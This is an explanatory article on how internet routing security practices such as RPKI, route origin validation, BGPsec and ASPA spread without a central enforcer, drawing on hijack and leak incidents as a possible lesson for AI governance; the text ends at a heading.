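# How safety practices spread without an enforcer, from internet routing to AI

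## How internet routing works and why no one can order a network to secure it

Internet routing is the process by which independently run networks find paths for data across one another. No central authority runs the internet, so each network's operator decides which routes to use, which to pass on and which safeguards to install. The ISP Column (2025) counted 83,739 networks on one day in May 2025. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, but the protocol does not check whether those announcements are true. Engineers have proposed remedies since the 1990s, and each operator chooses whether to adopt them. This makes routing one of the longest-running examples of how a safety practice spreads when each actor decides for itself.

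The same question arises for artificial intelligence. A developer trains an AI model; a deployer puts one to use in a product, service or organisation. Each company largely decides for itself how hard to test a model before release, how closely to monitor it afterwards, and how much freedom to give an AI agent (a system that takes actions over many steps, often on computers that belong to someone else). No government has authority over every such company, and careful choices cost the company money while much of the benefit goes to others. Network operators have worked under similar conditions for three decades, mostly in public view, so their record is useful, though it may not transfer to AI. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, while there are tens of thousands of networks, and outsiders can observe BGP announcements far more easily than a laboratory's internal tests.

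### A route, step by step

Engineers call each network an *autonomous system* (AS). One organisation runs it under its own routing policy, and a number identifies it. A network holds one or more *prefixes*, each a block of addresses that it announces as a unit. For instance, the prefix 192.0.2.0/24 fixes the first 24 of an address's 32 bits, so it covers the 256 addresses from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255.

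Take five invented networks, with addresses and numbers from the ranges that the IETF's *IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation* and Huston's *Autonomous System (AS) Number Reservation for Documentation Use* (2008) set aside for examples. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, writes the internet's technical standards.)

- A clinic, AS 64496, holds 192.0.2.0/24.
- North, AS 64500, is a large provider that sells the clinic its connection and buys from no one.
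- South, AS 64501, is another large provider. North and South carry each other's traffic without payment.
- A school, AS 64505, is a customer of South.
- A hosting company, AS 64510, holds 198.51.100.0/24 and buys connections from both North and South.

The clinic announces its prefix to North with a path that contains only its own number, 64496. North adds its number, 64500, to the front and passes the announcement to South and to the hosting company with the path 64500 64496. South does the same for its own customers, so the school receives the path 64501 64500 64496. Data for the clinic then travels the opposite way, from the school to South, to North, and finally to the clinic.

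A router stores the routes each neighbour has announced but passes on only the one it has picked as best. According to *BGP in 2025* (2026), by the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, if North withdraws its route, South's router searches the routes it has stored from other neighbours and announces the best one. If there are none, it announces that it can no longer reach the prefix.

The school never hears from the clinic itself. APNIC's *Why is securing BGP just so damn hard?* (2019) compares the process to the spread of a rumour, because each network repeats what its neighbours told it, after applying its own policy, and no original statement survives for anyone to check it against.

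### How a network chooses

Networks usually consider money first when choosing a route. Goldberg, in *Why Is It Taking So Long to Secure Internet Routing?* (2014), describes the two relationships that matter most. A customer pays a provider to carry its traffic in both directions, while two *peers* carry each other's traffic for free. A route through a customer therefore earns money, and many networks set their routers to choose it over a route through a peer. A route through a provider costs money and tends to come last. When price does not decide, networks commonly choose the shorter path. The hosting company has two routes to the clinic, both through providers, and picks the one through North because it is two networks long instead of three. Networks typically do not consider how well a route is performing at that moment.

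The same economics govern which routes a network announces. By Goldberg's rule of thumb, a network announces a route to a neighbour only if the neighbour is a customer, the prefix is the network's own, or the route runs through one of the network's customers. So the hosting company does not pass North's route to the clinic on to South. If it did, it would be carrying traffic between two providers and paying both of them.

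A router compares routes by price and length only when they lead to the *same* prefix. If its table contains two different prefixes that both include the destination address, it uses the longer, more specific prefix. For example, 192.0.2.0/25 covers the first 128 of the clinic's addresses, so the router sends traffic for those addresses along the /25 route instead of the route to 192.0.2.0/24, even if the /25 route is more expensive or less direct.

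### Hijacks and leaks

Suppose the hosting company, through a typing error or on purpose, announces 192.0.2.0/24 to South as its own. This is a *hijack*, in which a network announces a prefix it has no right to. South now has a false route from a customer, one network long, and the true route from a peer, two networks long. It chooses the false route because it comes from a customer and is shorter, so the school's data for the clinic goes to the hosting company. North still uses its direct customer route to the clinic, so whether traffic reaches the clinic or the hosting company depends on where the sender is in the network.

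A more-specific hijack is worse. The hosting company announces 192.0.2.0/25 instead, a prefix that the clinic never announced and for which there is no competing route. South accepts it and, since it comes from a customer, passes it on to North. North's table now contains both the clinic's /24 and the false /25, and the longer match wins. Even the clinic's own provider sends half of the clinic's traffic to the wrong place, and a second announcement for the upper 128 addresses would take the other half. (Many real operators discard IPv4 prefixes longer than /24, so in practice the victim is a larger block. When Pakistan Telecom took YouTube offline in 2008, its /24 beat YouTube's /22.)

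In a *route leak*, the hosting company passes North's genuine route on to South, with the path 64510 64500 64496. Because the hosting company is its customer, South prefers this route to its own shorter peer route, and the data it carries for the clinic now goes through the hosting company on its way to North. The data still arrives unless the load exceeds the capacity of the company's lines. Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues (2016), in *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks*, define a leak as the spread of an announcement "beyond [its] intended scope" and compare this form to a hairpin turn. They write that most leaks come from accidental misconfiguration.

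Hijackers can also deliver the data to its intended destination. After the first hijack, the hosting company could read the school's traffic and forward it through North, whose route to the clinic still works, and users would notice nothing. Other networks cannot always recognise the false announcement either, because several networks may originate the same prefix for good reasons, such as being closer to users in different places. Goldberg points out that sometimes only the legitimate holder can be certain of a hijack.

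### What each defence checks and what it misses

Networks have used *prefix filtering* since the late 1990s. South keeps a list of the prefixes that the hosting company may announce, in this case only 198.51.100.0/24, and discards any other announcement from that customer. This stops both hijacks and the leak. But the method works only where the list is short, which in practice means on links to customers. North cannot keep such a list for a peer as large as South. The clinic, which suffers the damage, cannot install the filter on South's network.

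A filter also depends on accurate data, which operators often take from public routing registries where networks describe their own routes. APNIC's *A survey on securing inter-domain routing* (2021) reports that these registries do not restrict who may publish data about which addresses, mix old entries with current ones, and contradict one another.

The *Resource Public Key Infrastructure* (RPKI) uses signed statements instead. The five regional registries that allocate internet addresses also issue certificates for them. The clinic uses its certificate to sign a *Route Origin Authorization* (ROA), which states that AS 64496 may originate 192.0.2.0/24 but nothing more specific than a /24. Other networks run software that regularly collects all these records, verifies the signatures and gives the routers a plain table. The routers themselves do no cryptography (Mirdita, Schulmann and Waidner,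 2024, *SoK: An Introspective Analysis of RPKI Security*), so the system runs on existing equipment.

*Route Origin Validation* (ROV) is the comparison of incoming announcements with that table. Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues (2013), in *BGP Prefix Origin Validation*, give it three possible results:

- *Valid*: at least one ROA covers the prefix, names the network at the origin of the path and allows a prefix of that length.
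- *Invalid*: at least one ROA covers the prefix, but none matches on origin and length together.
- *NotFound*: no ROA covers the prefix.

Both of the hosting company's hijacks are Invalid. The leak is Valid, because the clinic is at the origin of the path. A deliberate forgery is also Valid if the hosting company announces the path 64510 64496, as though the clinic were its direct neighbour. Mohapatra and colleagues concede this in the standard, which they describe as protection against misconfiguration more than security in the strong sense. The length limit still reduces the damage from such a forgery. If the clinic's ROA had allowed a /25, the forger could have announced one and drawn traffic from everywhere. Because the ROA allows only a /24, the forged route has to compete with the real one on price and path length.

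*BGPsec* lets networks detect forged paths. Each network signs the announcement it sends, and the signature covers the prefix, the path so far and the receiving network's number. The clinic has signed an announcement to North but none to the hosting company, so the hosting company cannot produce a valid path 64510 64496. BGPsec does not stop the leak, because every signature on it is genuine. A larger problem is that an announcement continues unsigned once it reaches a network without BGPsec, and its path is no longer protected from there, as Lepinski and Sriram (2017) explain in *BGPsec Protocol Specification*. Protection therefore starts within small groups of neighboring adopters and spreads only as those groups expand and connect. Routers must also sign and verify announcements as they work, which Goldberg warns could require new hardware.

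*Autonomous System Provider Authorization* (ASPA) requires less. Each network publishes a signed list of its providers. The clinic lists North, and North publishes a record that it has none. *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026) bases the check on the shape of a legitimate path, which climbs from customer to provider, may cross between peers once, and then descends from provider to customer. A route that South receives from one of its customers should contain only climbing steps.

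The clinic's list confirms that the step from the clinic to North in the leaked path is a climb. The next step, from North to the hosting company, would be a climb only if the hosting company were North's provider. North's record rules that out, so South can reject the route. The forged path 64510 64496 fails in the same way, because the hosting company is not on the clinic's list. If North had published nothing, the leak would be classified as Unknown, and the recommended policy is to treat Unknown like Valid. The network at fault does not need to cooperate. Two adopters can already benefit when there is a non-adopter between them, which is not possible with BGPsec.

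ASPA does not replace ROV, because a hijacker who openly claims to be the origin announces a path with no forged links. ASPA may also miss forgeries by a network's own provider. It is still new, and the specification by Azimov and colleagues was a draft as of August 2026. According to a January post to the NANOG mailing list (2026), a forum for North American network operators, 556 networks had published an ASPA record, about 0.5 percent of the total.

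Applied to what the hosting company might announce to South, and assuming that the clinic and North have published their records, the four defences give these results:

| Announcement to South | Prefix filter | ROV | BGPsec on the whole path | ASPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack: 192.0.2.0/24, path 64510 | Stops it | Stops it | Relies on ROV | Relies on ROV |
| More-specific hijack: 192.0.2.0/25, path 64510 | Stops it | Stops it | Relies on ROV | Relies on ROV |
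| Forged origin: 192.0.2.0/24, path 64510 64496 | Stops it | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Leak: 192.0.2.0/24, path 64510 64500 64496 | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it |

The column for prefix filters makes them look better than they are, because the culprit in this example is South's own customer. If South lets the hijacks through, North has no list to catch them with, but ROV and ASPA checks at North would still work.

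### Signing and enforcing

RPKI depends on two separate steps, usually taken by different organisations. The holder of a prefix *signs* it by publishing a ROA, and a network that receives routes *enforces* by rejecting Invalid ones. If the clinic signs but nobody enforces, the hijack still succeeds, so the number of signed prefixes does not show how many are protected. If South enforces but the clinic has not signed, the hijacked route is classed as NotFound and South accepts it, because many honest networks have not signed either.

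Under the standard, each operator decides what to do with Invalid routes. Mohapatra and colleagues call this "a purely local policy matter" and say that router software must not exclude a route because of its validation result unless someone has configured it to.

The protection also depends on which network rejects false routes. If South does, the school is protected without doing anything, but if only the school does, it gains little. After the first hijack, South offers the school only the false route, so the school rejects it and cannot reach the clinic at all. After the more-specific hijack, the school rejects the /25 and sends its data to South along the genuine /24, but South follows its own table and still delivers the data to the hosting company.

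### Who holds which power

Nobody in this example could have ordered South to filter or to enforce, but someone could on the NSFNET, the US research network that came before the public internet. *The myth of the decentralised internet* (Mathew, 2016) describes how routing worked there, drawing on more than 30 interviews with people who built and ran the early internet. The operators of the NSFNET's central backbone kept a database of routing information. A new network or prefix took effect only once it was in the database, and the backbone and regional networks blocked any announcement that did not match.

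After the NSFNET passed into private hands in 1995, a successor database had no backbone network behind it, and no one could make networks use it. Many stayed out, some because an entry would have revealed their customers to competitors. The change in ownership and layout removed the enforcer, although the protocol stayed in use.

The IETF defines BGPsec and ROV, and equipment makers need its specifications so that their products work together, but it cannot require a network to switch anything on. Even the ASPA draft, which recommends rejecting Invalid routes, leaves the policy to the operator.

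Each of the five regional registries serves roughly one continent: ARIN covers North America, LACNIC Latin America, RIPE NCC Europe, AFRINIC Africa, and APNIC the Asia-Pacific region. They have concrete power because they allocate addresses and stand at the root of RPKI. Mirdita and colleagues note that an authority high in the hierarchy can revoke a certificate unilaterally, without giving a reason, and that the registries are subject to the laws of the places where they operate. A false or missing record can make an honest network's routes Invalid. Some operators are reasonably wary, because a registry's mistake or a court's order can cut off more of the internet as more networks enforce RPKI. But a registry cannot make any network enforce it, so its power over routes depends on networks' willingness to act on its records.

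Governments can impose rules on the networks in their own territory, but no government's territory includes every network. Even within their territory, they have often preferred advice to rules. US cybersecurity guidance urged operators to act (reported in Digital Watch, *White House urges better security for internet routing protocol*), and the federal recommendations in *Border Gateway Protocol Security and Resilience* (Sriram and Montgomery, 2025) are voluntary for anyone outside government.

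Large transit providers may be the closest thing to an enforcer. According to Mathew, a few tens of networks connect countries and continents, and smaller networks depend on them. South could refuse the hosting company's announcements or write conditions into their contract. But it cannot instruct North, which is its equal, and the hosting company can switch to another provider. APNIC notes that neither side of a BGP connection has to accept the other's routes, and that "there is no such thing as the routing police". Any network can therefore refuse another's routes as a sanction, but it then loses a route and perhaps a paying customer.

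Mathew concludes that the internet is distributed, with several centres of power, and was never decentralised. This fairly corrects the usual claim that no one is in charge. Several bodies can compel some networks in some respects, but none can compel all networks to secure their routes.

### Dates

- 1989: The first version of BGP becomes a standard.
- 1995: The NSFNET passes into private hands.
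- 2008: Pakistan Telecom hijacks YouTube's addresses.
- 2010: China Telecom hijacks about 15 percent of the internet's prefixes.
- 2012: The IETF publishes the design of RPKI.
- 2013: The IETF publishes the standard for ROV.
- 2016: The IETF publishes a working definition of route leaks.
- 2017: The IETF publishes the standard for BGPsec.
- 2025: Networks in the RIPE NCC region can readily publish ASPA records.
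- 2026: The IETF working group reaches consensus on the ASPA check, which remains a draft in August.

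## What routing accidents and attacks show

Real networks have suffered every fault in the clinic example. Of the eight incidents below, the five from 1997 to 2024 probably caused worldwide damage by mistake, while the three from 2026 look like attacks. In most of the incidents, a carrier directly connected to the network at fault could have blocked the false route but passed it on.

### Mistakes that large carriers passed on

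On 25 April 1997 a router at AS 7007, a small American provider, took in a large part of the internet's routing table and announced it again as its own. The router had split the prefixes into /24s and erased the paths, so routers that received the false routes preferred them to the real ones. Sprint, the carrier that connected AS 7007 to the rest of the internet, accepted them. Traffic from much of the internet then went to AS 7007, which could not carry it. Engineers unplugged the router within about 15 minutes, as one of them explained to the NANOG mailing list, but the false routes kept circulating among other networks for hours. A prefix filter at Sprint would have contained the fault. Providers adopted such filters at about that time, perhaps because the incident had alarmed them, though Goldberg's account of the filters does not make that connection.

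On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom hijacked YouTube's traffic while trying to block the site inside Pakistan, as the authorities there wanted. It announced to its customers a /24 from inside YouTube's /22, so that it could discard whatever they sent there. The announcement leaked to PCCW, the carrier that gave Pakistan Telecom its global connection, and PCCW passed it on. By Goldberg's account, the false route needed only minutes to draw in YouTube traffic from two-thirds or more of the internet. Pakistan Telecom could not have forwarded that traffic to YouTube, because all its neighbours had chosen the false route and it had no working path left.

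About 80 minutes into the outage, YouTube's engineers announced the same /24 themselves, and soon afterwards two /25s, which took precedence because they were longer still. PCCW withdrew the false route roughly an hour later. A filter at PCCW would have prevented the outage, but PCCW had little reason to install one because most of the people who lost access to YouTube were other companies' customers.

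Filters of that kind would not have helped on 8 April 2010, when China Telecom originated about 15 percent of the internet's prefixes for 18 minutes. The false routes reached AT&T over a link between peers, where carriers do not normally keep lists. In an example Goldberg traces, a prefix belonging to the American mobile operator Verizon Wireless, AT&T chose the false route because it was shorter than the real one. Level 3, another large carrier, kept its real route because that was shorter than the false one. Because some carriers keep their real routes in this way, hijacking 15 percent of prefixes diverts much less than 15 percent of traffic.

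Some of the diverted data still arrived because other China Telecom routers kept a correct route and the company had the capacity to carry the load. A spy would want the data to arrive, but Goldberg knows of no evidence that the incident was anything other than a misconfiguration. Route origin validation (ROV) at AT&T could have caught the false origins if the address holders had signed records authorizing the correct ones, but the registries did not open RPKI, the system for signing those records, for general use until the following year.

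RPKI was available by 24 June 2019, but it did not prevent that day's route leak. DQE Communications, a provider in Pennsylvania, used software that split other networks' prefixes into longer ones, each covering fewer addresses, to steer its own outgoing traffic. DQE leaked these routes to a customer, the metals manufacturer Allegheny Technologies, which passed them to its other provider, Verizon. This was the same kind of leak as the hosting company's in the clinic example, but the longer prefixes made it worse. Verizon accepted and spread the routes, making Allegheny the preferred path to parts of Amazon and of Cloudflare, a firm that delivers and protects other companies' websites.

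Cloudflare estimated that it lost about 15 percent of its global traffic at the worst point. It had signed its routes. The ROA for one affected block, a /20, did not allow longer prefixes, so the leaked /21s were Invalid and Verizon could have rejected them automatically. A simple cap on the number of prefixes Verizon accepted from Allegheny would also have stopped the leak. The leak ended after about two hours because Cloudflare reached DQE, which stopped sending the routes. Verizon still had not answered Cloudflare more than eight hours after the leak.

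Cloudflare was a victim again on 27 June 2024. It runs a free service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Eletronet, a Brazilian network, announced that single address, written 1.1.1.1/32, as its own. Most networks discard announcements for a single address, but one large carrier treated this one as a request to drop traffic. Carriers let customers under attack make such requests by announcing the flooded address with a special tag, and then drop everything sent there. In this case the address did not belong to the customer, and the carrier cut its own customers off from Cloudflare's service.

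At about the same time, another Brazilian network leaked the genuine 1.1.1.0/24, which sent some traffic on long detours. Cloudflare counted some 300 affected networks in 70 countries. The ROA for 1.1.1.0/24 named Cloudflare as the origin and allowed nothing longer than a /24, so the /32 was Invalid on both counts. Operators often exempt requests to drop traffic from ROV, because the prefix for a single address is nearly always longer than a ROA permits. The carrier did not check the request against a public record, although it could have.

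### From false origins to false paths

RPKI records are public, so an attacker can look up in advance which false announcements will pass. In August 2026, someone attacked Softaculous, whose addresses were covered by a permissive record. Softaculous makes software for web-hosting companies, including Virtualizor, a tool for managing virtual servers. Its update server and billing site were in 162.55.80.0/24, a small part of a /16 held by the German hosting company Hetzner. According to Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026), a network called NexonHost began announcing the /24 at 20:57 UTC on 28 August, through a carrier called Zet.net.

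The forged path ended in Hetzner's AS number, so NexonHost appeared to be passing on a Hetzner route. *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, from the network-monitoring company Kentik, explains that ROV classed the route as Valid because Hetzner's ROA named Hetzner as the origin and allowed any prefix length from /16 to /24. The forged route also had no real one to compete with, because the attacker announced a more-specific /24 and no legitimate /24 route existed.

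The hijack then defeated a separate safeguard. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which the issuer Let's Encrypt grants automatically after checking that the applicant controls the site. The hijacked route carried this check to the attacker's server, which passed it and obtained a valid certificate. Customers' machines therefore gave no warning, and some downloaded a malicious Virtualizor update. Virtualizor says a handful of servers were infected but cannot list them, because the requests went to the attacker's machine and Softaculous has no logs of them.

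Virtualizor measured the spread with data from 368 networks that report their routes to a public collector. All 368 carried the false route at some point, and about 72 percent preferred it at the peak. Over the whole 33 hours the average was only 28 percent, because the route was unstable and disappeared for about 11 hours. These are shares of networks, and the share of traffic may have been quite different.

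After repeated appeals from Softaculous, Hetzner ended the first wave on the morning of 29 August by announcing the /24 itself, the same remedy YouTube had used 18 years earlier. The diversion of traffic stopped within minutes. But Hetzner's /24 later disappeared from the routing tables, and that evening the attacker came back for another ten hours.

NexonHost and Zet.net could have stopped the route with filters. Hetzner could have made the route Invalid by limiting its ROA to the /16, but its own emergency /24 would then also have been Invalid until it published a new record. If Hetzner had published a list of its providers, Zet.net could also have used ASPA to reject the claim that NexonHost was Hetzner's neighbour.

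In a longer campaign the same summer, one attacker changed methods. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026), from a project that builds BGP analysis tools, reconstructs the campaign from public archives. On 10 June, AS 402425 began originating /24s inside blocks belonging to China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom. By 7 July, it and a second network, AS 198474, had hijacked 13 of them, mostly in bursts, and the median announcement lasted 5.5 minutes. None of the 13 had a ROA.

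From 19 July, AS 402425 kept the real origin in the path and inserted itself directly above it, as though it were China Unicom's provider. ROV could not catch the forgery because the origin was genuine. The 13 hijacked prefixes had contained 3,328 addresses, while the six blocks in the first forged paths contained about 1.44 million. On 1 August the forged paths covered 1,294 China Mobile prefixes. That number later settled at 225, fell to 76, and reached zero after 14 October.

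Those numbers probably overstate the damage, because the forged paths had to compete with real routes and the archives record routes but not the data sent over them. Any harm fell on the customers of the three Chinese carriers. IPTP carried the June bursts and the first forged path, six networks carried the routes on 1 August, and Cogent, one of the world's largest carriers, carried them from 18 August. Any of these other carriers could have intervened by asking why a little-known network was offering a route to China Mobile.

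This case does not prove that ROV drove the attacker to switch from forging origins to forging paths. The first 13 prefixes were unsigned, so ROV was not blocking the older method when the campaign began. The attacker may have wanted to avoid alarms triggered by changes of origin, or to reach larger address blocks. Goldberg had already described path forgery in 2014 as a known way around RPKI.

In November 2026 an attacker used a forged path to steal computing work from Bitcoin miners. Miners earn money by running calculations, and many of them work through a *pool*, a company that hands out tasks and shares the rewards. *SECURITY ALERT*, published by the pool Braiins on 25 November, lists 19 episodes in Latin America between 7 and 12 November, one in Brazil on 16 November and four on 20 November, mostly in Europe. Each of the last four hit between 1,050 and 1,600 mining sites. The machines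 reconnected to the usual name and address and kept running at full speed, but they were working for an impostor. Their protocol, Stratum V1, is unencrypted and gives miners no way to check who they are connected to.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Биткоин-майнеров обокрали, даже не взламывая их оборудование* that the false route covered 256 of the 4,096 addresses in the legitimate block and named the real holder as its origin. Some providers rejected it thanks to RPKI, which makes sense if the ROA, unlike Hetzner's, did not allow a /24. Other providers accepted it, and monitoring systems that checked only the origin missed it. On the evening of 20 November, a provider blocked the network that was spreading the route. Similar announcements for the addresses of other large pools were still visible on 22 November, although thousands of unrelated services share those addresses.

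The sums were small. EconoTimes' *Braiins Says BGP Campaign Affected More Than 1,000 Mining Sites* (2026) puts the diverted rewards below $17,000, but Antipov writes that Braiins disclosed no figure. Braiins offers the encrypted connections it urges miners to adopt, so it has a commercial interest in warning them about the attacks.

### Do disasters drive adoption?

If disasters pushed networks into adopting defences, dated changes in practice should follow them. The table lists what came after each incident.

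| Incident | What followed, and when | A lasting change in routing practice? |
|---|---|---|
| AS 7007, 1997 | Various providers used prefix filters from the late 1990s | Possibly, but with no exact date or proven link |
| YouTube, 2008 | YouTube's counter-announcements and PCCW's withdrawal, the same day | No sign of one at PCCW, which passed on a similar fault in 2012 |
| China Telecom, 2010 | The IETF published the design of RPKI in 2012 | Doubtful, since the work had begun in 2006 |
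| Leak through Verizon, 2019 | Cloudflare began to publish which carriers enforce in April 2020 | A campaign by a victim, ten months later |
| Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1, 2024 | Cloudflare shut a connection with Eletronet the same day | Emergency measure only |
| Softaculous, August 2026 | Hetzner announced the /24 on 29 August | No, the measure lapsed the same day |
| Chinese networks, June to October 2026 | ROAs covered 12 of the 13 hijacked prefixes by 6 November | Yes, against the method the attacker had already dropped |
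| Bitcoin mining, November 2026 | A provider blocked the culprit on 20 November; Braiins released a free encrypting proxy on 25 November | Too early to tell; the proxy protects miners, not routes |

The Chinese case is the only one with a measured change in routing practice soon after the incident, but a wider drive to sign Chinese address space could also explain that change. The other responses were mostly repairs.

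PCCW is the clearest counterexample. In November 2012, more than four years after the YouTube outage, the Indonesian provider Moratel leaked a route to Google. PCCW preferred this route because Moratel was a customer, and sent Moratel so much traffic that parts of its network failed. Goldberg judges that properly configured filters at PCCW might have prevented both incidents. If a worldwide outage reported in the news did not lead PCCW, the carrier responsible, to filter Moratel's routes, it seems unlikely to have led uninvolved carriers to filter their customers' routes.

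The mining industry was warned in 2014, when researchers at Dell SecureWorks described an attacker who had exploited the same weakness in Stratum V1. The attacker had hijacked routes from 51 networks and taken about $83,000 in mining rewards. Braiins admits that the industry then treated the attack as "rare enough to live with" for years. Most of the world's mining power still used the unencrypted protocol when the attacks came in 2026.

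Networks have also adopted safeguards without a recent disaster. In February 2019, AT&T announced that it was rejecting Invalid routes from its peers, four months before the leak through Verizon. The China Telecom incident was one of the largest on record, but four years later Goldberg found ROAs for only about 4 percent of routes.

There is only weak evidence that an incident soon leads networks to change. Incidents may have a slower effect. Engineers still cite the YouTube hijack, and an old incident may help one of them win a budget years later, which would not show up in a list of dates. The cases do suggest that mainly the victims react. YouTube, Cloudflare and Hetzner acted within hours, but each could change only its own announcements, records and connections. The carriers that could have blocked the false routes had lost much less. Incidents might therefore encourage signing, which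 a victim can do for itself, more than enforcing, which other networks have to do for it.

### What case reports cannot show

When a filter discards a false route, nobody writes an incident report. Some providers rejected the mining hijack, but their refusal became public only because others let it through. Case reports therefore do not show how often the defences work, and relying on them makes the defences seem worse than they are.

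Some successful attacks are also hard to notice. *The NTT network that isn't NTT*, by Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and other abuse, describes a network that posed as the Japanese telecommunications company NTT and hijacked dormant address ranges from Siemens and others. Hijacking unused addresses takes no website down, so the holder may not notice. Interception can be just as hard to detect. Goldberg mentions short-lived hijacks in 2013 that sent selected traffic through Iceland and Belarus, which became known because Renesys, a monitoring company, reported them.

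It is rarely clear who caused a routing incident or why, even when the incident is well documented. The malicious update shows that someone clearly meant to attack Softaculous, but the routing data trace the attack only as far as NexonHost. Kentik thinks that an intruder or a customer may have exploited the company's weak security. Cimpanu (2026), in *BGP hijack targets Virtualizor to deliver malicious updates*, calls the attacker unidentified. The routes alone also can't show whether the 2010 China Telecom incident was an engineer's mistake or deliberate spying.

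Famous cases are also not typical of routing incidents. CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026) reports that Curator, a Russian security company, counted 11 global route leaks and one global hijack from July to September 2026, whereas most of the cases in this section are hijacks. The hijack count also depends on how Curator defines "global", since the Softaculous hijack and most of the forged paths on Chinese networks occurred in the same three months.

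Curator also found that the number of networks committing hijacks was 38.2 percent lower than a year earlier, and credits the spread of ROAs. The drop may be evidence of prevented hijacks, which case reports miss. But a count can also fall because attackers have changed methods. When BGPKIT first searched for the Chinese campaign, it looked only for false origins and concluded that the hijacking had ended on 7 July, though it had continued for more than three months after that.

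## Models of why networks adopt or wait

The carriers that could have stopped the worst routing incidents lost little from them. Economists call a cost that one party's choice imposes on others an *externality*, and they expect that party to take too little care when the externality is large. Routing also has a *collective-action problem*. Some defences bring almost no benefit to the first network that installs them but a large benefit once most networks have them, so each network can sensibly wait for the rest, even though all would gain if all acted.

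Researchers have modelled both problems on maps of the real internet. Their work explains fairly well why BGPsec, the protocol in which every network on a route signs the announcement, has not spread. Nobody tried the remedy the researchers proposed, so it is less clear whether it would have worked.

### What a lone adopter gains

A provider that filters its customers' announcements mainly protects other people, as PCCW would have done in the YouTube hijack. Goldberg calls the incentives to filter lopsided. But fairly few networks need to act. Goldberg's research suggests that if every provider with at least 25 customer networks filtered properly, a large fraction of the internet's networks could no longer launch hijacks or leaks. Filtering also works from the first day, whatever other networks do, so a provider that cares about its reputation can start alone.

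Signing and enforcing depend on each other, so neither helps a network that acts alone. Goldberg still considers the incentives to do both effective, because a signer protects the routes that lead to it and an enforcer protects the routes it chooses. Mirdita and colleagues are less hopeful. They describe a circle in which operators hold back because few others use the system, which keeps its use low. They point to a proposal, drawn from evolutionary game theory, that enforcing networks should send hijack warnings to neighbours that don't enforce. The warnings would give those neighbours some protection and might lead them to want more.

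Geoff Huston, chief scientist of the Asia-Pacific registry, is even more pessimistic in APNIC's *Is secured routing a market failure?* (2022). He argues that checking signatures leaves a network no better off while only some routes are signed, because a signature can identify a true route but an unsigned route may be either true or false. This is too strong for ROAs, since a single ROA makes every rival origin for the prefix it covers Invalid. A network that rejects Invalid routes therefore gains protection for each signed prefix, however few there are.

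Huston's argument fits BGPsec much better, because a single gap in the path removes the protection. He writes that an adopter bears the cost immediately but benefits only when the last operator joins.

| Defence | What a lone adopter gains | What increases the gain | Who else benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering customers | A little, from the first day | Nothing others do | Every network the false routes would have reached |
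| Signing | Nothing yet | Other networks enforcing, above all large carriers | Networks that enforce |
| Enforcing | Nothing yet | Other networks signing | Its customers, and the signers |
| BGPsec | Nothing | Adoption by every network on a path | Other adopters on that path |

A network might still adopt early if someone paid it to, but Huston finds no one who would. Customers rarely know what routing security is, and they have not paid extra even for IPv6, the newer format that allows more addresses, which is much easier to explain. Banks and websites would benefit, but they already encrypt their traffic and prove their identity with certificates, and would need to even if routing were secure.

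Secure routing therefore looks like a public good, since a network that pays for it improves routing for everyone but cannot charge them for the benefit. Huston considers a legal mandate, which would make rivals pay too, so that careful networks would not be at a disadvantage. He doubts that it would work, partly because a national law doesn't apply in other countries and partly because he thinks the technology is not ready.

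The claim about banks and websites is the weakest step. The attacker who hijacked Softaculous in August 2026 used the false route to obtain a valid certificate, so certificates, which were supposed to make routing security unnecessary, depended on routing themselves. Huston had described this kind of attack in APNIC's earlier essay, from 2019, on why BGP is hard to secure. But website owners would have to understand this dependence before they would pay to remove it.

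### A tipping point in numbers

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 identical networks, each values full path security at 10 a year, and running it would cost each one 3 a year. If a share *f* of the others has adopted it, a network that adopts it too can verify its routes to about that share of destinations, so it gains about 10*f* a year.

| Share that has adopted (*f*) | Yearly gain (10*f*) | Yearly cost | Net result for an adopter |
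|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | +7 |

A network therefore waits while *f* is below 0.3 and adopts once it is above. If no network has adopted, none will, and if all have, none will leave, although each is 7 a year better off when all have adopted. The share of 0.3 is a tipping point, below which adopters drop out and above which adoption continues without help.

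A network that cares more about security is no more willing to go first. Even a bank that valued path security at 1,000 would gain nothing as the only adopter, because that value would be multiplied by zero. The first adopters need some other reason, such as a subsidy, a legal duty or good publicity.

A subsidy has to last until adoption passes 30 percent. Suppose a government pays 250 networks to adopt and then ends the program. Each network gains 2.5 a year but pays 3, so they switch the protocol off and the money is wasted. If the program reaches 310 networks, each gains 3.1, and the government can stop paying. The payments can also shrink as adoption grows, from 3 for the first network to 1 for a network that joins when a fifth of the others have.

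A guarantee might be cheaper still. The government could promise to cover adopters' losses until adoption passed 30 percent. If 310 networks believed the promise and adopted together, none would have a loss to claim, but it would be hard to convince that many.

Adoption also has an externality in this example. Suppose 200 networks have adopted. The next one would gain about 2 at a cost of 3, so it stays out. If it joined, each of the 200 would gain one more destination with a verifiable route, worth 0.01 a year to each and 2 in total. All 201 networks together would gain about 4 for a cost of 3, but the network making the decision would receive only half of that gain.

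Adoption figures also overstate how many paths are secure. If a share *f* of networks adopt, each adopter can verify its routes to a share *f* of destinations, so about *f* × *f* of all paths are fully secured. That is 9 percent of paths at 30 percent adoption, 25 percent at 50 percent, and 81 percent at 90 percent.

This square rule assumes that the networks in the middle of the path have also adopted. If adopters were scattered at random, a path through four networks would be secure with probability *f*⁴, or about 6 percent when half of networks have adopted. The rule roughly holds if the large carriers in the middle adopt early, because any network on the path that hasn't adopted is then usually at one of the two ends.

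### Competition for traffic as a lever

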